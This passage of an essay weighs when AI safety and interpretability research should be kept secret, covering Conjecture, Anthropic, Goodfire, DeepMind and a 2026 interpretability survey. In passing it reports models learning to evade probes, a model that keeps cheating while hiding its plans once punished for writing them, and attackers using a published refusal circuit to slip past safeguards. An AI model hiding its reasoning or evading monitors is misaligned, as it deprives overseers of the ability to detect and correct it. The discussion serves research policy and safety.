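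Conjecture's more detailed 2022 policy divides projects into secret (only named people may know about them), private (certain groups may know about them), and public. Any new project that could conceivably help capabilities starts as secret. Publishing a private result requires agreement from everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company. Staff who deliberately leak information lose their jobs.

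The policy treats anything that makes networks train faster as dangerous to share, including code, techniques and theories that lead to techniques. It even covers revealing that Conjecture uses, or is interested in, a published technique for faster training, because this would draw attention to the technique. This is partly reasonable, because published ideas often go unused for years until someone shows that they are worth using. For example, Baichuan's researchers adopted short convolutions three years after Primer.

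Conjecture published the policy so that others could hold it to account and organisations with similar rules could trust each other more easily. It also admitted that most ideas are useful mainly because they help other people think, a benefit that is lost when the ideas are kept secret.

### Anthropic and Goodfire

Anthropic decides case by case whether to publish its research. One of its researchers said in 2023 that it considers no area of research always safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and it has a formal review for difficult cases. The researcher thought it would be irresponsible to describe in detail what Anthropic considers safe to publish, so outsiders can't check how well the review works.

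Goodfire has published a detailed account of its method for reducing hallucinations but has held back some other methods of guiding training. Its co-founder Dan Balsam said in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an early 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the company wants to work in public as much as possible. Tom McGrath, its chief scientist, gave both safety and commercial reasons for holding methods back. The safety concern is that a researcher who publishes every step may find only at the last one that the work is dangerous, when the earlier steps can no longer be withdrawn.

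McGrath's argument addresses part of the objection to delay, because a delay is useful if researchers spend it looking for dangers. But Goodfire sells its expertise, in contracts that start at over a million dollars, so it would have a reason to keep its best methods secret even if they were safe. The hallucination work also shows a benefit of openness. Within days of its release, the safety organisation FAR.AI published its own study of when models learn to evade such probes, and McGrath praised it for exploring the question in more detail.

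Publishing this kind of research can also prevent mistakes. OpenAI showed that if developers punish a model for writing down plans to cheat, it may keep cheating without writing down the plans. The podcast's host pointed out that keeping such a result secret would leave other developers to make the same mistake unknowingly.

### Commercial limits on publication

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would make it publish less. Google DeepMind's later restrictions had more to do with competition. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that, besides the six-month embargo on some papers, the company blocked others altogether. According to Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting tides*, DeepMind says the rules spare researchers wasted effort by telling them early what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

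Commercial and safety concerns both give companies reason to withhold methods that make training cheaper, but commercial concerns can lead them to withhold much more. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that DeepMind held back work showing weaknesses in its own models and in OpenAI's. Publishing such work would help people judge the models' risks and probably do little to speed up training.

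A similar conflict arose in 2026 over outside evaluators, who examine models for risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon made a similar statement. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators working inside them could take trade secrets to rivals.

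Companies' worry about leaks is reasonable, since outside evaluators may see methods that would save a competitor months. One proposal would bar evaluators from working inside two companies at once, which protects secrets without censoring findings. Redaction is riskier, because the facts a company considers most valuable can be the ones outsiders need to judge how dangerous a model is. Any policy that withholds findings for fear of speeding up AI gives companies another respectable reason to redact.

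### Which results to review first

Barez and colleagues' survey, published in November 2026, has a section on the risks of interpretability, and faster capabilities progress is not among them. It divides the risks into four kinds:

| Kind of risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Epistemic | An incomplete analysis makes people believe that a model is safe |
| Operational | A method that worked in tests stops working in deployment without anyone noticing |
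| Adversarial | Attackers use a published explanation to get around a safeguard |
| Opportunity cost | Interpretability takes money and people from more useful safety work |

The survey's discussion of dual use is about attackers exploiting published research. For example, if researchers publish the circuit that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, someone with access to the model may write requests that don't activate it. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to work with developers to fix such weaknesses before publishing, and sometimes to leave out the details. But they reject dual use as a reason to restrict interpretability research itself, because openness lets other people check results and discover failures.

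The omission suggests that speeding up AI is not one of these researchers' main worries about interpretability. They don't examine whether interpretability speeds up AI, so the omission is not evidence that the effect is zero.

The strongest candidates for review are results that include a specific change to a model or its training that is easy to make. One example is smeared keys, which Anthropic's researchers used to test their explanation of induction heads. A reviewer would also have to ask who already knew something similar. Withholding smeared keys would have achieved little, because similar ideas in Primer and RWKV were already public.

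General rules for training large models deserve care before publication, because developers can apply them to every model they build. Tests for deception raise a different problem, and it may be enough to publish the method while keeping some of the test cases private. Explanations of a deployed model's safeguards should go to its developer first. Most other work, such as new examples of known circuits, replications and warnings about training methods that backfire, would probably speed up capabilities only a little, and other researchers lose something if it isn't published.

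Conjecture's policy would keep much more than this secret, at least at first. At the other extreme, one safety researcher argued in 2023 that people should publish almost all interpretability work because its side effects matter far less than other concerns. Others would decide earlier, when choosing what to research. The leading researcher who opposed secrecy thought that anyone whose result would do harm if published should probably have chosen another project. A colleague agreed that it is often better not to do such work, since secrets can leak and other people can copy what they learn.
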